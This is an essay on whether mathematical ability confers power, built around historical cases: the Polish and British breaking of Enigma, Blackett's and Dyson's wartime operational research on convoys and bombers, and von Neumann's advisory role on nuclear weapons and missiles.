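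Grace's most striking example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his extraordinary intelligence, joined the project, but it still took a hundred thousand people several years. She thinks some individuals may have saved the project a great deal of work, but that the most likely candidates were people who managed the work rather than people who did the science.

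The Manhattan Project example shows that a brilliant mathematician can't replace a hundred thousand workers, most of whom were building and running factories. It is weak evidence of how much difference von Neumann made. One person's calculations would have been a tiny part of the total effort, but if they had brought the bomb forward by even a month, the wartime American government would have gained enormously. Von Neumann would also have needed the other workers to get any use out of the calculations.

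Patel similarly argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. A US president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and would not become much more powerful by getting better at abstract reasoning. Patel suggests that extreme power may correlate less with such reasoning than with height. This seems to be wrong, at least for chief executives in Sweden, where mental ability predicted who got the job considerably better than height did. Ability can also be nearly a requirement for power without distinguishing the most powerful person from the runners-up.

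For groups, Patel thinks intelligence matters much more. He relies on the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Patel explains this by saying that intelligent people benefit those around them, because smarter societies save more and cooperate better. The correlation between countries is weak evidence for this, since rich countries have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores. But if Patel is even partly right, most of the power that comes from mathematical skill goes to people other than mathematicians. He expects AI to gain influence in a similar way, through automated firms that outcompete other firms, rather than through a single system that outthinks everyone.

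Mathematics may be an exception to the rule that one mind adds little to what a society can do. In a footnote, Grace imagines grading mathematical problems by difficulty. If several people can solve problems at level 9 and nobody can solve one at level 10, then society can't solve a level 10 problem either. An AI that reached level 10 would be only slightly better than the best human, but it could do something that all of humanity could not. A hundred thousand ordinary workers can dig a bigger hole than one strong worker, but they can't necessarily find a proof that the best mathematicians have failed to find. The Riemann hypothesis was a level 10 problem until Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026.

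Whoever owned such a system could sell answers that nobody else could supply. How much power this gave them would depend on what the answers could be used for. For instance, a method for reading an enemy's messages could give them more power than an army would.

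## How codebreakers turned mathematics into secret information

Enigma was the cipher machine that Germany's armed forces relied on most in the Second World War. It looked like a portable typewriter. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard and three wheels with scrambled wiring. A fixed reflector then sent the current back by a different path to light up another letter. The right-hand wheel moved one place at every keystroke, so pressing the same key again usually gave a different letter. The recipient set an identical machine to the same starting position, typed in the scrambled text and read off the original.

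The wheels could go in six orders and 17,576 positions, and joining six pairs of letters on the plugboard multiplied the number of settings by about 100 billion. The Germans believed that an enemy who captured a machine still couldn't read anything without the day's settings. But the reflector introduced two weaknesses. If E came out as A, then A came out as E at the same position, and no letter could come out as itself.

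### Permutations and stolen keys

The Polish army's Cipher Bureau was the first to put mathematicians to work on Enigma. Poland feared a German invasion, and its codebreakers had been trying to read the machine's messages since 1928 without success. The bureau ran a codebreaking course in Poznań for mathematics students who spoke fluent German, and in September 1932 it hired three of them, Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski. Rejewski had spent a year studying the mathematics of insurance, and he might well have made a career of it if the bureau hadn't hired him.

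Rejewski's method used permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects, here the alphabet. A German operator chose a three-letter key for each message and typed it twice at the start, and every operator began from the same machine position that day. The first and fourth letters of a message therefore stood for the same unknown letter. Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, gives the example openings dmq vbn, von puy and puc fmq. The first links d to v, the second links v to p, and the third links p to f. With 60 to 80 messages from one day, Rejewski could follow these links through the whole alphabet until every chain closed into a loop. On one day the loops had ten, ten, two, two, one and one letters.

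He proved that loops always come in pairs of equal length. The reflector makes the machine swap letters in 13 pairs at any one position. Say it swaps letter 1 with letter 2 in first place, 2 with 3 in fourth place, 3 with 4 in first place, and so on. Going from first place to fourth then takes letter 1 to letter 3, letter 3 to letter 5, and eventually back to letter 1. The even-numbered letters form a second loop of the same length, which runs the other way. So any two letters the machine swaps lie in different loops of the same length.

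This still left thousands of possibilities, and Rejewski chose among them by guessing how people behave. He supposed that lazy operators would pick keys such as aaa. On the day in question, a and s were the two loops of one letter, so the machine must have swapped them, and the key aaa would come out starting with s. In Rejewski's *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, he lists three messages that began with s. In two of them, the second letter lay in a loop of the wrong length. When he took the third to be aaa, many of the day's other keys turned into bbb and ccc. A mathematics-only AI could have proved the theorem about loops, but would have had no reason to try aaa first. (It might not have needed to, since a modern computer can check thousands of possibilities in an instant.)

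He now knew the message keys but not how the wheels were wired. Write *S* for the effect of the plugboard, *N* for the right-hand wheel, *Q* for everything beyond it, and *P* for a shift of one place along the alphabet. The permutation that produced the first letter of each message was then

$$A = S\,(P N P^{-1})\,Q\,(P N^{-1} P^{-1})\,S^{-1}$$

which follows the current in through the plugboard and wheel, around the rest of the machine and back out. The other five letters gave five more equations, with the wheel shifted by two to six places. Rejewski knew the left-hand sides, but had three unknown permutations on the right, and even decades later he did not know whether the equations could be solved in that form.

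In December 1932, French intelligence gave the Poles tables of the German settings for September and October, including the plugboard connections. The tables came from Hans-Thilo Schmidt, a German who spied for France, according to Codes and Ciphers' *Virtual Bletchley Park*. Once Rejewski knew *S*, he could combine the equations to eliminate *Q*. Two comparisons each left him with a few dozen possible solutions for the wheel, and only one solution appeared on both lists.

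Even this failed at first, because Rejewski had assumed that the keyboard connected to the wheels in the same order as on the commercial Enigma. The bureau almost gave up. Then he guessed that the order was alphabetical, and the first test worked. Rejewski thought the same detail had defeated the British. When the two countries' codebreakers met in July 1939, Dillwyn Knox, Britain's leading expert on Enigma, first asked how those connections ran.

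Rejewski called the stolen material the decisive factor. He knew of a method that didn't need it, but that method required two days when the Germans used nearly the same wheel settings, which he expected only once in several hundred days, and then a great deal of work. He doubted that his chiefs would have waited. But the French had the same documents and, according to Chalkdust's *How Polish cryptographers first broke the unbreakable cipher*, found it hard to deduce the wiring from them. So neither the theft nor the mathematics was of much use alone.

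A Warsaw factory then built copies of the machine, and young clerks deciphered messages on them, using the settings that the three mathematicians found each day. In a two-week count early in 1938, the Poles read about three-quarters of the Enigma messages they intercepted. In December 1938 the Germans added two new wheels, and the next month they connected more letters on the plugboard. These changes made the Polish methods much less effective. The Poles gave what they knew to Britain and France in July 1939. Germany invaded five weeks later, and the Polish army was too weak for codebreaking to save the country.

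### How the bombe used contradictions

The Polish methods depended on the Germans typing each key twice. Knox warned that they might stop at any moment, and most of them did in May 1940. By then Turing had designed the bombe, which used the text of the message instead of the repeated key. It needed a crib, which was German text the codebreakers guessed was in the message. They could often guess routine phrases, because German weather stations opened their reports in set ways and one station confirmed every evening that it had lit its beacons as ordered. Since the machine never encrypted a letter as itself, a codebreaker could slide the crib along the encrypted text and rule out any position where a letter in the crib lined up with the same letter in the text.

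*Turing's Treatise on Enigma* (Turing, 1999), a manual he wrote in 1940, works through a crib that means "no additions to preliminary report". Here are the crib's first ten letters, with the scrambled text below.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed German | K | E | I | N | E | Z | U | S | A | E |
| Scrambled text | D | A | E | D | A | Q | O | Z | S | I |

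At both position 2 and position 5, E comes out as A. The plugboard joins E to an unknown letter, *x*. If *x* enters the wheels at position 2, the letter that the plugboard joins to A comes out. If that letter enters the wheels at position 5, *x* must come out again. This holds however the Germans set the plugboard, so codebreakers can search for the wheel positions without trying the huge number of plugboard settings. Positions 3 and 10 form a second loop, through E and I. A wrong wheel position passes the test for each loop only about one time in 26, and the full crib contains five independent loops.

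The bombe had many copies of the Enigma's wheels, wired together to match the loops in the crib. At each wheel position, it assumed that the plugboard joined E to some letter, and current flowed to every other pairing that followed from that assumption. Turing's example assumes that E is paired with X. This implies that E is also paired with B, D, F and many other letters, which is impossible because each letter has only one partner. At a wrong wheel position, the current usually reached all 26 possible partners for E, so none of them could be right. At the correct position, the false partners all implied each other, so the current reached all of them and left only the true partner unconnected. In the example, the unconnected letter was L, and the bombe stopped.

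Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, made the bombe far more effective. If the plugboard joins P to V, it also joins V to P, so he added a board of wires, the diagonal board, that connected each such statement to its reverse. Many more deductions could then be made from a short crib. The treatise has a table for estimating how often the improved bombe would stop by chance. For a crib that links ten letters and has three loops, the loops alone would allow about 26 false stops per wheel order, and the diagonal board reduces this to about 0.4. Someone had to check each stop by hand, and Turing thought that more than five per wheel order was hardly feasible.

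The mathematicians needed engineers, led by Harold Keen of the British Tabulating Machine Company, to build a machine that applied this logic. They had also asked electricians for a circuit that could test all 26 partners of a letter at once. Turing wrote that the electricians would probably have succeeded in a few more months, but that the mathematicians had not told them all the essentials of the problem, and then found a mathematical solution first. The first bombe reached Bletchley Park in March 1940. According to Copeland's *Enigma*, the mature machine had ten miles of wire and a million soldered connections, and the number of bombes grew from five in June 1941 to around 200 by the end of the war.

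The German navy's messages were harder to read, because its operators disguised their message keys a second time with printed tables of letter pairs. Hugh Alexander, who later ran the naval Enigma section, wrote that Frank Birch thought the cipher could be broken because it had to be, while Turing thought so because it would be so interesting to break. By the end of 1939, Turing had worked out how the system operated, but he could not read current messages without the tables. In 1940, the British navy called off a plan to capture the necessary documents from a German vessel. Birch reported that Turing and a colleague came to see him "like undertakers cheated of a nice corpse". In March 1941, British sailors captured a month's Enigma settings from a German armed trawler, and the codebreakers used them to reconstruct the tables.

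### Scoring the evidence

The navy's operators chose three wheels from a set of eight, which gave 336 possible orders. Turing estimated that testing one order might take about 25 minutes, so a single bombe would have needed almost two days to try them all, even testing three at a time. He devised Banburismus to rule out most of the orders with pencil and paper. Each of the first five wheels moved its neighbor on at a different letter. If the codebreakers could work out the distance between the wheels' starting positions in two messages, they could often show that a particular wheel was not in the right-hand slot.

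To align two messages, the codebreakers wrote one above the other and slid it along. At the correct alignment, the machine had enciphered each pair of letters in the same way, so two identical German letters produced two identical scrambled letters. Such matches are fairly frequent in real language because some letters are much more common than others. According to *Bayes at Bletchley Park* (Simpson, 2010), two letters of naval German matched about 1 time in 17 at the correct alignment, compared with 1 time in 26 at a wrong one. Różycki had used the same regularity against Enigma in Poland.

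Turing weighed these matches with Bayes' theorem, a rule for changing one's mind in response to evidence:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence if the guess is right}}{\text{chance of the evidence if the guess is wrong}}$$

Multiplying hundreds of these factors by hand is slow, so he used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a wartime paper that Britain kept secret for decades, defines the deciban, a unit of evidence that multiplies the odds by 10<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 1.26. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. A match multiplies the odds by (1/17) ÷ (1/26), or 1.53, adding 1.85 decibans. A mismatch multiplies them by (16/17) ÷ (25/26), or 0.979, subtracting about 0.093 decibans.

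Suppose that two messages overlap by 100 letters and that 8 of the pairs match. The score is

$$8 \times 1.85 - 92 \times 0.093 \approx 14.8 - 8.6 = 6.2 \text{ decibans}$$

so the odds that this alignment is right are about 4.2 times what they were before. But there were about 50 possible alignments, so the odds started at 1 to 49 and are now only about 1 to 12. With this overlap it would take 14 matches to make the alignment more likely than not, and even a correct alignment produces only about 6 on average. Single matches are therefore weak evidence. The codebreakers also needed long overlaps, a separate theory of how much a run of matching letters was worth, evidence from many pairs of messages, and judgment.

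Codebreakers also had to judge the starting odds themselves, because Bayes' theorem doesn't provide them. In one example, Turing puts the chance of a certain pattern at 1 in 5 million and admits that part of the calculation is "a complete guess".

The method became useful on a large scale only when people without mathematical training could apply it. Clerks punched each message as holes in long sheets of paper printed in Banbury (hence "Banburismus"), slid one sheet over another above a light, and counted the places where light came through. Edward Simpson, who worked on a Japanese naval code at Bletchley, describes a similar system in which mathematicians put the scores in a book, and civilians and women from the naval service looked them up and added them.

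### From Bletchley Park to a convoy

The results became powerful when the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, acted on them. Suppose German headquarters orders a group of submarines to form a line across a stretch of the Atlantic. A British listening station writes down the scrambled letters. Once Bletchley has the day's settings, a typist enters the message into a machine set up to work like an Enigma, which produces the original German. The naval section sends the contents to the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre, where officers compare the submarines' positions with the convoys' planned routes. An officer then orders a convoy to steer around the line, without needing to tell the merchant captains why.

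In June 1941, the first month in which Bletchley read the main naval cipher without long delays, German submarines in the North Atlantic did not sight any convoys for the first 23 days. Part of the credit belongs to the sailors who had boarded a German weather ship in May and taken the June settings, and who soon captured the July settings as well. "Ultra" was the code name for what the Allies learned from the most important enemy ciphers. Harry Hinsley worked in Bletchley's naval section and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) reports that submarines sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month from March through June and 120,000 tons a month in the rest of the year. He cites a calculation that the decrypts saved about 350 ships in those months.

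But decrypts were useful only to commanders who could act on them. Britain had the German plan for the attack on Crete in good time in May 1941 but still lost the island, although the Germans suffered heavy losses. By March 1943 there were so many submarines in the Atlantic that convoys could no longer steer around them. The Allies drove them off that spring with more aircraft, better radar and stronger escorts, which Ultra helped them use well. Other scientists advised the Admiralty on questions such as the best size for a convoy.

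The codebreakers' own work also depended on people with authority. In October 1941, Turing, Welchman, Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry wrote to Churchill that their section was very small and its needs trivial, so they found it hard to make the responsible officials understand how urgent those needs were. Jack Copeland writes in his introduction to *Letter to Winston Churchill* (Turing, Welchman and colleagues, 1941) that officials in Whitehall had ignored their requests, although the shortages would have been easy to fix. Secrecy presumably made this worse, since the codebreakers could not tell most officials why they needed typists.

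The letter's other complaints, in The National Archives' copy, are quite mundane, and mathematics could not have solved them. Some of the skilled men in the section that sorted punched cards could now be called up for military service. Some of the radio traffic from the Middle East had gone undeciphered since May for lack of typists. Someone had promised in July that the women's naval service would take over testing the bombes' results, but it had not yet done so.

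Churchill could solve them in a day, and he already knew how valuable the work was. He received summaries of the decrypts in locked boxes to which only he had the key, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), and he had visited Bletchley six weeks before the letter. Four unknown codebreakers seem unlikely to have got the same response from a prime minister who had never seen their results.

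### Did it shorten the war?

Hinsley argued that Ultra shortened the war but did not win it. Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from it, the Soviet Union had survived the first German offensives without any that he knew of, and he thought the Allies would have won anyway once the United States had joined the war. Without Ultra, he thought, the German general Erwin Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, delaying the Allied conquest of North Africa by at least a year. The Allies would still have defeated the German submarines, but too late to invade France in 1944. They might have had to wait until 1946, by which time Germany would have had better submarines, jet aircraft and finished coastal defenses.

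This is an estimate of when the Western Allies could have invaded France, not of when the war would have ended. Hinsley asked whether the Soviets might have defeated Germany in the meantime and what the Allies would have decided about the atomic bomb, and said that not even a counterfactual historian could answer. He was sometimes more cautious about the total. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* records his personal view that the war would certainly have lasted a year longer without the codebreakers, and perhaps two.

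Some historians think the danger at sea was smaller than this account suggests. Clay Blair argued in *Hitler's U-Boat War* that German submarines never came close to cutting Britain's Atlantic supply line. If he is right, the decrypts still saved many ships and lives but may not have changed the date of the invasion much.

Bletchley could not read German submarines' Atlantic messages from February to December 1942, because the German navy had added a fourth wheel to their Enigma machines. Allied losses on the convoy routes rose enormously when the submarines returned there in the autumn, but Britain did not run out of food. This is a poor natural experiment on the value of codebreaking, because Germany also had many more submarines by then and its own codebreakers were doing well.

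The German navy's codebreakers read much of the cipher that the British and American navies used for Atlantic convoys, from early 1942 until the British replaced it in June 1943. This sometimes let German commanders learn a convoy's new route and move their submarines into its path. On land, the Germans read the cipher of the US military attaché in Cairo from January to June 1942, which gave Rommel a good deal of information about the British army he was fighting. The power a side gains from codebreaking depends partly on how well the enemy does it. Hinsley's estimate of what the Allies would have lost without their codebreakers assumes that the Germans kept theirs. If neither side had been able to read the other's messages, the Allies would have lost less than he estimated.

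All these estimates are for Ultra as a whole, which by 1945 employed almost 9,000 people at Bletchley alone and had also depended on the Poles, a French-run spy and the boarding parties. Turing's own counterfactual effect must be smaller. Alexander wrote that it is hard to be sure anyone was indispensable to breaking naval Enigma, but that if anyone was, it was Turing. Suppose that without Turing someone else would have solved the same problems six months later. If the Allies had therefore gone without naval Enigma decrypts for the second half of 1941, Turing's contribution would have been roughly the 350 ships in Hinsley's lecture. That is far less than shortening the war by two years, but still a very large effect for one person's intellectual work.

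### Who kept the gain

The British state and its allies kept nearly all the benefit of the codebreaking. In July 1941, the Foreign Office thanked Turing, Welchman and Alexander and gave them £200 each, more than half the annual pay from Turing's Cambridge fellowship. After the war Turing received the Order of the British Empire, a fairly modest honor. The codebreakers could not sell their methods or take them to a rival employer, but the state could keep using them.

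Secrecy also stopped the codebreakers from turning their success into reputation, perhaps the most valuable thing they could have gained from it. Britain did not allow them to talk about their work, and the public learned of it only in the 1970s. *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* credits the disclosures to Gustave Bertrand, the French officer who had passed on the stolen settings, and a British officer, F. W. Winterbotham. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb could advise governments or write for newspapers with the authority of people who had helped end the war. Bletchley's mathematicians could not claim that authority because they could not explain what they had done for several years.

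Rejewski did worse. He went back to Poland after the war and worked for twenty years as a clerk at various firms in his home town until he retired in 1967.

In 1952, a British court convicted Turing of gross indecency for a sexual relationship with another man, which was then a crime. He accepted hormone treatment instead of prison, and the government withdrew his clearance for secret work. He died two years later, when almost nobody outside the secret services knew what he had done in the war.

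## How wartime analysts and nuclear strategists advised governments

While codebreakers told commanders what the enemy was doing, other scientists advised them on how to use their own ships and aircraft, which often meant persuading them to change their plans. The British called this work operational research. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), the people who did it best were engineers and physicists. They needed some numerical training, a practical outlook and an ability to win cooperation, but they did not need to be eminent, and their mathematics was often simple.

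### Why larger convoys were safer

Patrick Blackett, a physicist who had fought at the Battle of Jutland as a young naval officer, led operational research for the British navy from the winter of 1941–42. After submarines sank many merchant ships in the autumn of 1942, Blackett's group looked for a remedy the navy could use quickly. The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones, so it favored convoys of about 40 ships and did not allow more than 60.

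Records from the previous two years suggested instead that larger convoys were safer. Convoys of fewer than 40 ships, averaging 32, had lost 2.5 percent of their ships, while larger ones, averaging 54, had lost 1.1 percent, according to the website Weapons and Warfare. That is about 0.8 ships per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so adding ships to a convoy did not seem to increase the number it lost.

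The analysts also found reasons to expect this result, which made it less likely to be a coincidence, such as larger convoys happening to sail at safer times. A submarine could sink a particular ship only if it found the convoy, got past the escorts and then picked that ship. The ocean is so big that a large convoy was hardly easier to find than a small one. A submarine that got past the escorts sank about the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, because even a small convoy contained more ships than the submarine could attack.

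A submarine's chance of getting past the escorts depended on how many there were per mile of the convoy's perimeter. In *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025) explain why this favors large convoys. Merchant ships fill an area, but escorts only have to guard its edge. A convoy with four times as many ships covers four times the area but has only twice the perimeter. If it also has four times as many escorts, they are twice as close together, and a submarine is half as likely to get through.

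HistoryNet quotes Blackett's claim that making convoys 50 percent larger would halve the number of sinkings. The argument above gives nearly the same answer. There would be a third fewer convoys to find, and the pooled escorts would be √1.5, or about 1.22, times as dense. Sinkings would therefore fall to

$$\frac{1}{1.5} \times \frac{1}{1.22} \approx 0.54$$

of their previous level.

The Admiralty had been assigning each convoy three escorts plus one for every ten merchant ships, a rule whose origin nobody seemed to know. Three convoys of 20 ships therefore got a total of 15 escorts, while a single convoy of 60 ships got only nine. Blackett pointed out that the rule contradicted the Admiralty's belief that large convoys were more dangerous.

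McCue writes in *Blackett's War*, a review of a book by Stephen Budiansky, that Blackett came across the question of convoy size while measuring how well ships and aircraft protected convoys. The Admiralty had not asked him about it. Before making his recommendation, he asked himself what size of convoy he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic in. After some weeks of argument, the Admiralty issued new orders in the spring of 1943, and convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing.

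It is hard to say how many ships the larger convoys saved. McCue credits them with a dramatic reduction in losses, but the official naval history, in ibiblio's *The Battle of the Atlantic*, attributes the Allied recovery that spring to small aircraft carriers, very long-range aircraft, groups of warships that reinforced threatened convoys, and the courage of the crews. These ships and aircraft arrived at about the same time as the larger convoys, and the Allies were also reading German messages, so comparing losses before and after can't separate the effects.

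### The gun turrets that Bomber Command kept

Freeman Dyson, later a famous physicist, joined the operational research section of the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command in July 1943, at age 19, after two years at Cambridge. The Command attacked German cities at night and usually lost about 5 percent of its bombers on each major raid. A tour was 30 operations, and only about a quarter of crews survived one.

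The Command told crews that they would become safer with experience. Dyson (2006) recalls in *A Failure of Intelligence* that he tested this claim by comparing experienced and inexperienced crews who flew on the same raid. Suppose 100 of the 400 crews on a raid were experienced and 20 crews did not return. If experience made no difference, about five of the 20 lost crews would have been experienced. Dyson compared the expected number with the actual number for each raid and added up the differences. He concluded that experience did not help.

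The likely reason was that German fighters were flying underneath the bombers in the dark and firing upward. The bombers' gunners rarely saw them. Dyson and his superior, Reuben Smeed, therefore wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber. This would have made the bombers 50 miles an hour faster and reduced each crew from seven to five. Even if the Germans had shot down as many bombers, each would have carried two fewer men. But Basil Dickins, who ran the section, never pressed the proposal on the commander, Sir Arthur Harris. Dyson thought Harris might have listened and that thousands of men might have lived.

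Another colleague tried to get larger escape hatches. In *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, a 1998 interview, Dyson said that about 12 percent of the men in British bombers that were shot down bailed out, compared with roughly half of the Americans. According to the Air Ministry history, 11 percent of men in missing Lancasters survived as prisoners, compared with 29 percent in Halifaxes, the other main British heavy bomber. The section suggested a new hatch for the Lancaster, but Dyson said nobody enlarged the hatches before the war ended.

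Dyson was writing six decades later, and nobody tested a heavy bomber without turrets in battle, so his estimate of the lives lost is uncertain. The official history also contradicts him about experience. After heavy Halifax losses in the autumn of 1942, the same section looked at the pilots who had gone missing. Those who had made fewer than three introductory trips lasted about two operations against main targets, while those who had made six lasted about eight. The Command then gave Halifax pilots more preparation. Both findings could be right, because upward-firing guns, which would have killed good and bad pilots alike, became common only later. Still, Harris could reasonably have hesitated if his analysts disagreed.

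### Why commanders took some advice and ignored the rest

Dyson's explanation was that Blackett was more independent than Dickins. Blackett was a renowned scientist who could threaten to resign because a university job was waiting for him, and the admirals respected his naval service. Dickins was a civil servant whose career depended on pleasing Harris. In the interview, Dyson said Bomber Command needed someone to tell it that its basic strategy was wrong, and Blackett would have done so.

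But Dickins seems to have had enough access to Harris. He was officially Harris's scientific adviser, with the right to see him whenever necessary, and he kept the job throughout Harris's time in command. Harris later wrote that fighting a modern war without a section like Dickins's would be "unthinkable", and he often took its advice. The Command sent its bombers over the target closer together because the section had found this reduced losses, and it told crews to stop trying to dodge anti-aircraft fire there by weaving. It also adopted Dickins's idea of using Oboe, a very accurate radio system, to mark targets for the other bombers. The section estimated that this made raids at least three times as effective.

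All this advice helped Harris improve what he was already doing. The section did not study which kinds of target the Command should attack. Harris had spent his career arguing that bombing could defeat Germany without a land invasion, and he was unlikely to welcome an analysis with a different conclusion.

Blackett did not always succeed either, even with his reputation. In February 1943, he estimated for a cabinet committee how many ships one Liberator, a long-range American bomber, could save by protecting convoys. *Slide-Rule Strategy* (MacKay, 2023) gives the arithmetic. Convoys without air cover had lost 75 ships in 43 days, or 1.74 a day, and convoys with it had lost 24 in 38 days, or 0.63 a day. Air cover therefore saved about 1.1 ships a day and took 3.9 flights a day, or about 3.5 flights for each ship saved. A Liberator lasted about 45 flights over the Atlantic, so it would save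 about 13 ships. It would also sink about one submarine, which Blackett took to be worth another three ships, making 16 in all.

Critics dismissed this as "slide rule strategy". Harris replied that diverting bombers to the Atlantic would make a negligible difference, but he offered no calculation of his own. The naval and air staffs seem to have accepted Blackett's reasoning, and they asked for more aircraft. But McCue writes that the advice did not overcome the quarrels between services and governments, and that the Allies arrived at something close to the right policy only because the United States insisted on how the military should use American-built bombers.

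The table compares the four proposals.

| Proposal | Adviser's access | Cost of the change | Whose interests it threatened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger convoys | Blackett had the admirals' respect | No new ships | Nobody's, though it contradicted Admiralty doctrine | Adopted within months |
| Liberators for convoys | Blackett reported to a cabinet committee | Fewer aircraft for bombing Germany | Bomber Command's | Delayed |
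| Marking targets with Oboe | Dickins could see Harris at any time | New equipment for a few aircraft | Nobody's | Adopted |
| Removing gun turrets | Dickins did not use his access | Altering the bombers | The gunners', whom the Command saw as gallant defenders | Never pressed |

Four cases are too few to show which factor mattered most. But access alone does not explain the results, since Blackett and Dickins each had one success and one failure. In both successes, the change served the interests of the organization that had to make it. The admirals who ran the convoys were desperate to lose fewer ships, so they benefited from learning that they were wrong about convoy size.

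Better mathematics would not have helped much with the failures. During the First World War, a British naval reservist named Appleyard produced a mathematical analysis of how to defend convoys, according to the Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*. The Admiralty printed the analysis early in 1918, but nobody acted on it.

Commanders can also use analysis to defend what they already want to do. *The area bombing of Germany in World War II* (1997) argues that misapplied operational research helped validate the British campaign against German cities, which did limited damage to Germany's war economy and workers' morale.

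### Guarding two targets with one defense

The argument for large convoys assumed that German submarines would keep slipping past the escorts and aiming at individual ships. If they had instead stayed at a distance and fired many torpedoes into the convoy as a whole, each torpedo would have been twice as likely to hit something in a convoy four times as large, because such a convoy looks twice as crowded from the side. Lloyd and colleagues calculate that a ship in the large convoy would then be twice as vulnerable, instead of half as vulnerable, as it was under the usual tactics. They simulated such an attack on a historical convoy that had lost 15 ships to 14 submarines over four days. In the simulation, 16 submarines sank 29 ships in a single attack.

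British naval analysts had considered this danger as early as 1940, but the Germans never adopted the tactic. If they had, the best convoy size and the best way to attack would have depended on each other. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. John von Neumann proved its first major result, the minimax theorem, in 1928.

In a simple case, a defender has two targets, worth 2 and 1, and can guard only one. An attacker can attack only one. If the attacker chooses the guarded target, the defender loses nothing. Otherwise, the defender loses the value of the attacked target.

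| | Attacker chooses the larger target | Attacker chooses the smaller target |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards the larger target | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards the smaller target | 2 | 0 |

If the defender always guards the larger target, the attacker will learn this and destroy the smaller one, for a loss of 1. Always guarding the smaller target is worse, with a loss of 2. The defender can do better by choosing at random. Let *p* be the chance of guarding the larger target. An attack on the larger target then costs the defender 2(1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on the smaller one costs *p*. The defender wants to keep the worse of these two numbers as low as possible, which means making them equal:

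$$2(1-p) = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

So the defender should guard the larger target two-thirds of the time, which makes the average loss 2/3 whichever target the attacker chooses. The attacker may know these odds, but must not know in advance which target the defender will guard on any particular occasion.

The attacker can do the same calculation. Let *q* be the chance of attacking the larger target. The average damage is 1 − *q* if the defender is guarding the larger target and 2*q* if the defender is guarding the smaller one. Both equal 2/3 when *q* is 1/3. The attacker should therefore usually attack the smaller target, because the defender is usually guarding the larger one.

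Both sides arrive at 2/3. The defender can make sure of losing no more than that on average, and the attacker can make sure of inflicting no less. Von Neumann proved that the two guarantees always meet when two players each have a finite number of options and one player's gain is the other's loss. If *L* is the average loss, then

$$\min_{\text{defender}}\;\max_{\text{attacker}} L \;=\; \max_{\text{attacker}}\;\min_{\text{defender}} L$$

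where each side may choose at random among its options. This is much harder to prove in general than in the example, and it is a remarkable result. Each side can find its best strategy without having to guess what the other is thinking.

But the theorem takes the targets' values of 2 and 1 as given. Someone has to judge how much a port matters compared with a factory, and if that judgment is wrong, a correct calculation can still produce a bad defense. If the more valuable target is really worth 4, the defender should guard it four-fifths of the time and will lose 0.8 on average. A defender who thinks it is worth 2, and so guards it only two-thirds of the time, could lose an average of 1.33 to an attacker who always attacks it.

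The theorem also requires that whatever one side loses, the other gains. This is roughly true of a submarine hunting a convoy, but not of two countries with nuclear weapons, which would both lose terribly in a war and both gain by avoiding it.

### Von Neumann in government

Von Neumann probably had more influence on a government than any other mathematician of the twentieth century. That influence began with his work on explosives, and little of it came from game theory. In 1943 he visited Los Alamos, the laboratory where the United States was developing the atomic bomb. A physicist there, Seth Neddermeyer, was trying to set off a nuclear explosion by crushing a piece of metal with ordinary explosives. Von Neumann, an expert on shock waves, showed that crushing the metal faster and harder would make it denser, so that a bomb would need less of it. He then helped design the arrangement of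 explosives that made the crushing even enough to work. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki used this method.

Von Neumann also sat on the committee that met in May 1945 to recommend targets for the atomic bombs, and it put Kyoto first on its list. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, removed the city because of its importance to Japanese culture and religion, and the committee could not overrule him. Von Neumann's calculations had helped make the weapon possible, but he had no authority over its use.

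After the war, John von Neumann advised the armed services on computers, nuclear weapons and missiles. In late 1953 Trevor Gardner, an air force official, asked him to chair a committee on long-range missiles. The air force was already developing one, Atlas, but required it to land within about 1,500 feet of a target thousands of miles away, which was far beyond what engineers could then achieve. In February 1954, the committee reported that new hydrogen bombs would make such accuracy unnecessary. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows with the cube root of the bomb's power, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys them ten times as far away. A missile could miss by two or three miles and still destroy its target. Hydrogen bombs would also soon be light enough for a much smaller rocket to carry.

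The air force reorganized the program that year, and in 1955 President Eisenhower gave it the highest national priority after von Neumann and others had briefed him. This is one of the clearest cases of a mathematician's advice changing what a government did, though it is uncertain how much would have been different without him. Bruno Augenstein, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had independently reached much the same conclusions within days of the committee's report. Gardner was also already convinced that the country needed the missile, and he wanted a committee that the generals would find hard to ignore. Von Neumann may have contributed his reputation as much as his analysis, but that reputation was itself a form of power, and he had earned it largely through mathematics.

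By the time of that briefing, Eisenhower had already appointed von Neumann to the Atomic Energy Commission, the five-member body that ran the country's nuclear program. He took office in March 1955. The post gave him authority of his own, but he learned that summer that he had cancer, and he died in February 1957.

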